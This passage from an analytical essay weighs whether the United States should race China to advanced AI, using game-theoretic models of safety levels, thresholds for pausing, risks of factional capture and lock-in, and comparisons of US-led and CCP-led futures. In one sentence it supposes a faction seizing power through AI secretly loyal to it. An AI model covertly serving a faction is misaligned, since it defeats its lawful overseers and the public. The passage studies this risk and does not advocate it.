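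When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore makes the leader more careful, as Anthropic argues. But the lead required for complete safety rises with enmity, from 0.5 when enmity is 0.5 to 1 when enmity is 1. Politicians who convince one another that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction increase the lead they need to be safe.

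In ChinAI, Ding cites this model to question whether a large American lead would be safer. The passage he quotes gives his doubt little support, because it is about adding teams, which in some cases reduces the danger, and not about the size of the lead.

Oddly, a disaster is least likely in the model when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This seems to count against the exchange of information that *The Closing Window* recommends, but the teams in the model cannot agree to slow down, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust such an agreement needs. Gan cites a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

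The model is also limited by its assumptions that somebody always builds the AI, nobody goes to war, and each team chooses its safety level only once. All the teams have the same enmity towards one another, so the model cannot represent the asymmetry claim, that one side's victory really would be worse. It also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. People have held such views, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall. They fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

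*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive when the winner gains a great deal, even though a disaster would hurt both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster must be to outweigh that fear. In its model, each of two states chooses either to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause, which makes its AI safe but slows it down.

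Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. Under the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause and considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that threshold, both race. For a state to pause even when the other races, it must consider a catastrophe at least about nine times as bad. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Doubling the technological uncertainty in the model lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then has less effect on who wins.

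A pause in this model still ends with one state safely winning the race to superintelligence, so the model leaves out the lasting balance of power that makes restraint attractive in the worked example. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger. Part of their evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

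### Who would hold American power

The value of 60 for an American monopoly depends on which Americans would control it. Suppose it would be worth 70 if they were accountable to courts and voters, but only 20, the same as a Chinese monopoly, if a faction had captured it, for example by using AI secretly loyal to it. A 20 per cent chance of capture gives an average of 60, which makes racing and holding back equally good. A 40 per cent chance lowers the average to 50, and holding back is then better, at 40.5 compared with 37 for racing.

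Someone can therefore admire American democracy and still oppose racing, if they think the race would endanger it. A secret national project might raise the chance of capture from 20 to 40 per cent, which in this example would be enough to change the answer.

Lock-in makes this problem worse. A constitution's long record is normally good evidence about the future, because it covers many governments and shows how well the country recovered from the bad ones. Suppose one American government in five would abuse an AI monopoly. Voters could ordinarily remove such a government at the next election. If lock-in occurred, the outcome would depend only on the government in office at the time, so there would be a one-in-five chance of permanent abuse.

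*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives reasons, besides loyal AI enforcers, why a regime might last so long. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy them unchanged. Advanced AI might also let people make commitments that bind them indefinitely, including ones that everyone involved comes to regret. So even a well-meaning American government could lock in a mistake.

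Two readers of *China won't win the AI race*, a LessWrong essay of June 2026, disagreed about what this means for the United States. One thought it was naive to expect democracy to control AGI, because whoever held power at the time could use AGI to keep it, and presidents, like CCP leaders, reach the top partly by seeking power. The other warned against confusing the American state with its current government, since American governments change often, though this distinction is sound only as long as they keep changing.

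A better argument for the United States, from a participant in the *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* discussion, is that it will have a couple of chances to change direction before anything becomes permanent, while China may have none. The number of chances depends on when advanced AI arrives. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, before the next president takes office in January 2029. If it took until 2040, Americans would have at least three more presidential elections first.

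The sooner a monopoly might arrive, the less the long history of American institutions matters and the more it matters who is president now. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who expected superintelligence soon and trusted those institutions because they had lasted for hundreds of years.

### Comparing the two futures

The values in the table are even harder to estimate than the chances, because a monopoly might last for centuries. The few direct comparisons of an American-led future with a CCP-led one are informal and reach different conclusions.

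*China won't win the AI race* concludes that a Chinese victory "wouldn't be much worse". The essay bases its predictions of how each country would share the wealth from AI on how it shares wealth now, and expects an American victory to help lock in an oligarchy. In the comments, the author imagines the United States using AI to automatically sanction people whose activism or opinions it disliked. The author would still rather American companies managed the new wealth, but calls this "the better of two bad options".

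The essay says much less about what the CCP would do. When a reader suggested that the party could use AI to enforce ideological conformity, the author admitted to being vague about this. This is a serious gap, because the essay is comparing two regimes that could be permanent.

In the other LessWrong discussion, one participant expected China to share the wealth more fairly, because the gains from American productivity have gone mostly to the very rich for about 50 years. Another replied that Xi has campaigned against inequality but opposes what he calls "welfarism", and has preferred investing in industry to helping households. This participant added that if AI put most Americans out of work, they could vote for a basic income within a few years. That reply is persuasive if AI leaves elections working, but not if a faction has already captured the government.

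The long-run case for an American-led future also does not depend on the claim that most people would be miserable under the CCP. If AI made the party impossible to overthrow, the party might have less reason to police speech, and AI might make central planning less wasteful. Many people could then live comfortably, although secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed their control in this way.

Even a comfortable future could be much worse than it needed to be. Over the past few centuries, people have learned to take the interests of women, ethnic minorities and animals more seriously, largely because someone was able to argue for them. Our descendants will probably find that we were wrong about other things, but only if people are free to say so. Taiwan allows this freedom and has much the same cultural heritage as mainland China, so the obstacle to it on the mainland is the CCP, not Chinese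 culture.

This is a good reason to prefer an American monopoly to a Chinese one, but also a reason to be wary of both. Aschenbrenner trusts democracy because he is unsure what the right values are. That uncertainty is also a reason to let several societies try different values. A balance of power would allow this, although some of those societies would be repressive.

People who care most about humanity's survival may consider the difference between the two monopolies small compared with extinction. If they value a Chinese monopoly at 50 in the original table, holding back wins by 46.5 to 45. Someone who thinks a future without freedom is worth almost nothing would value a Chinese monopoly near zero, and racing would win by about one point. Both margins are small because these debates mostly compare one monopoly with the other. In the table, a one-point change in the value of a balance of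 power matters eight times as much as the same change in the value of a Chinese monopoly.
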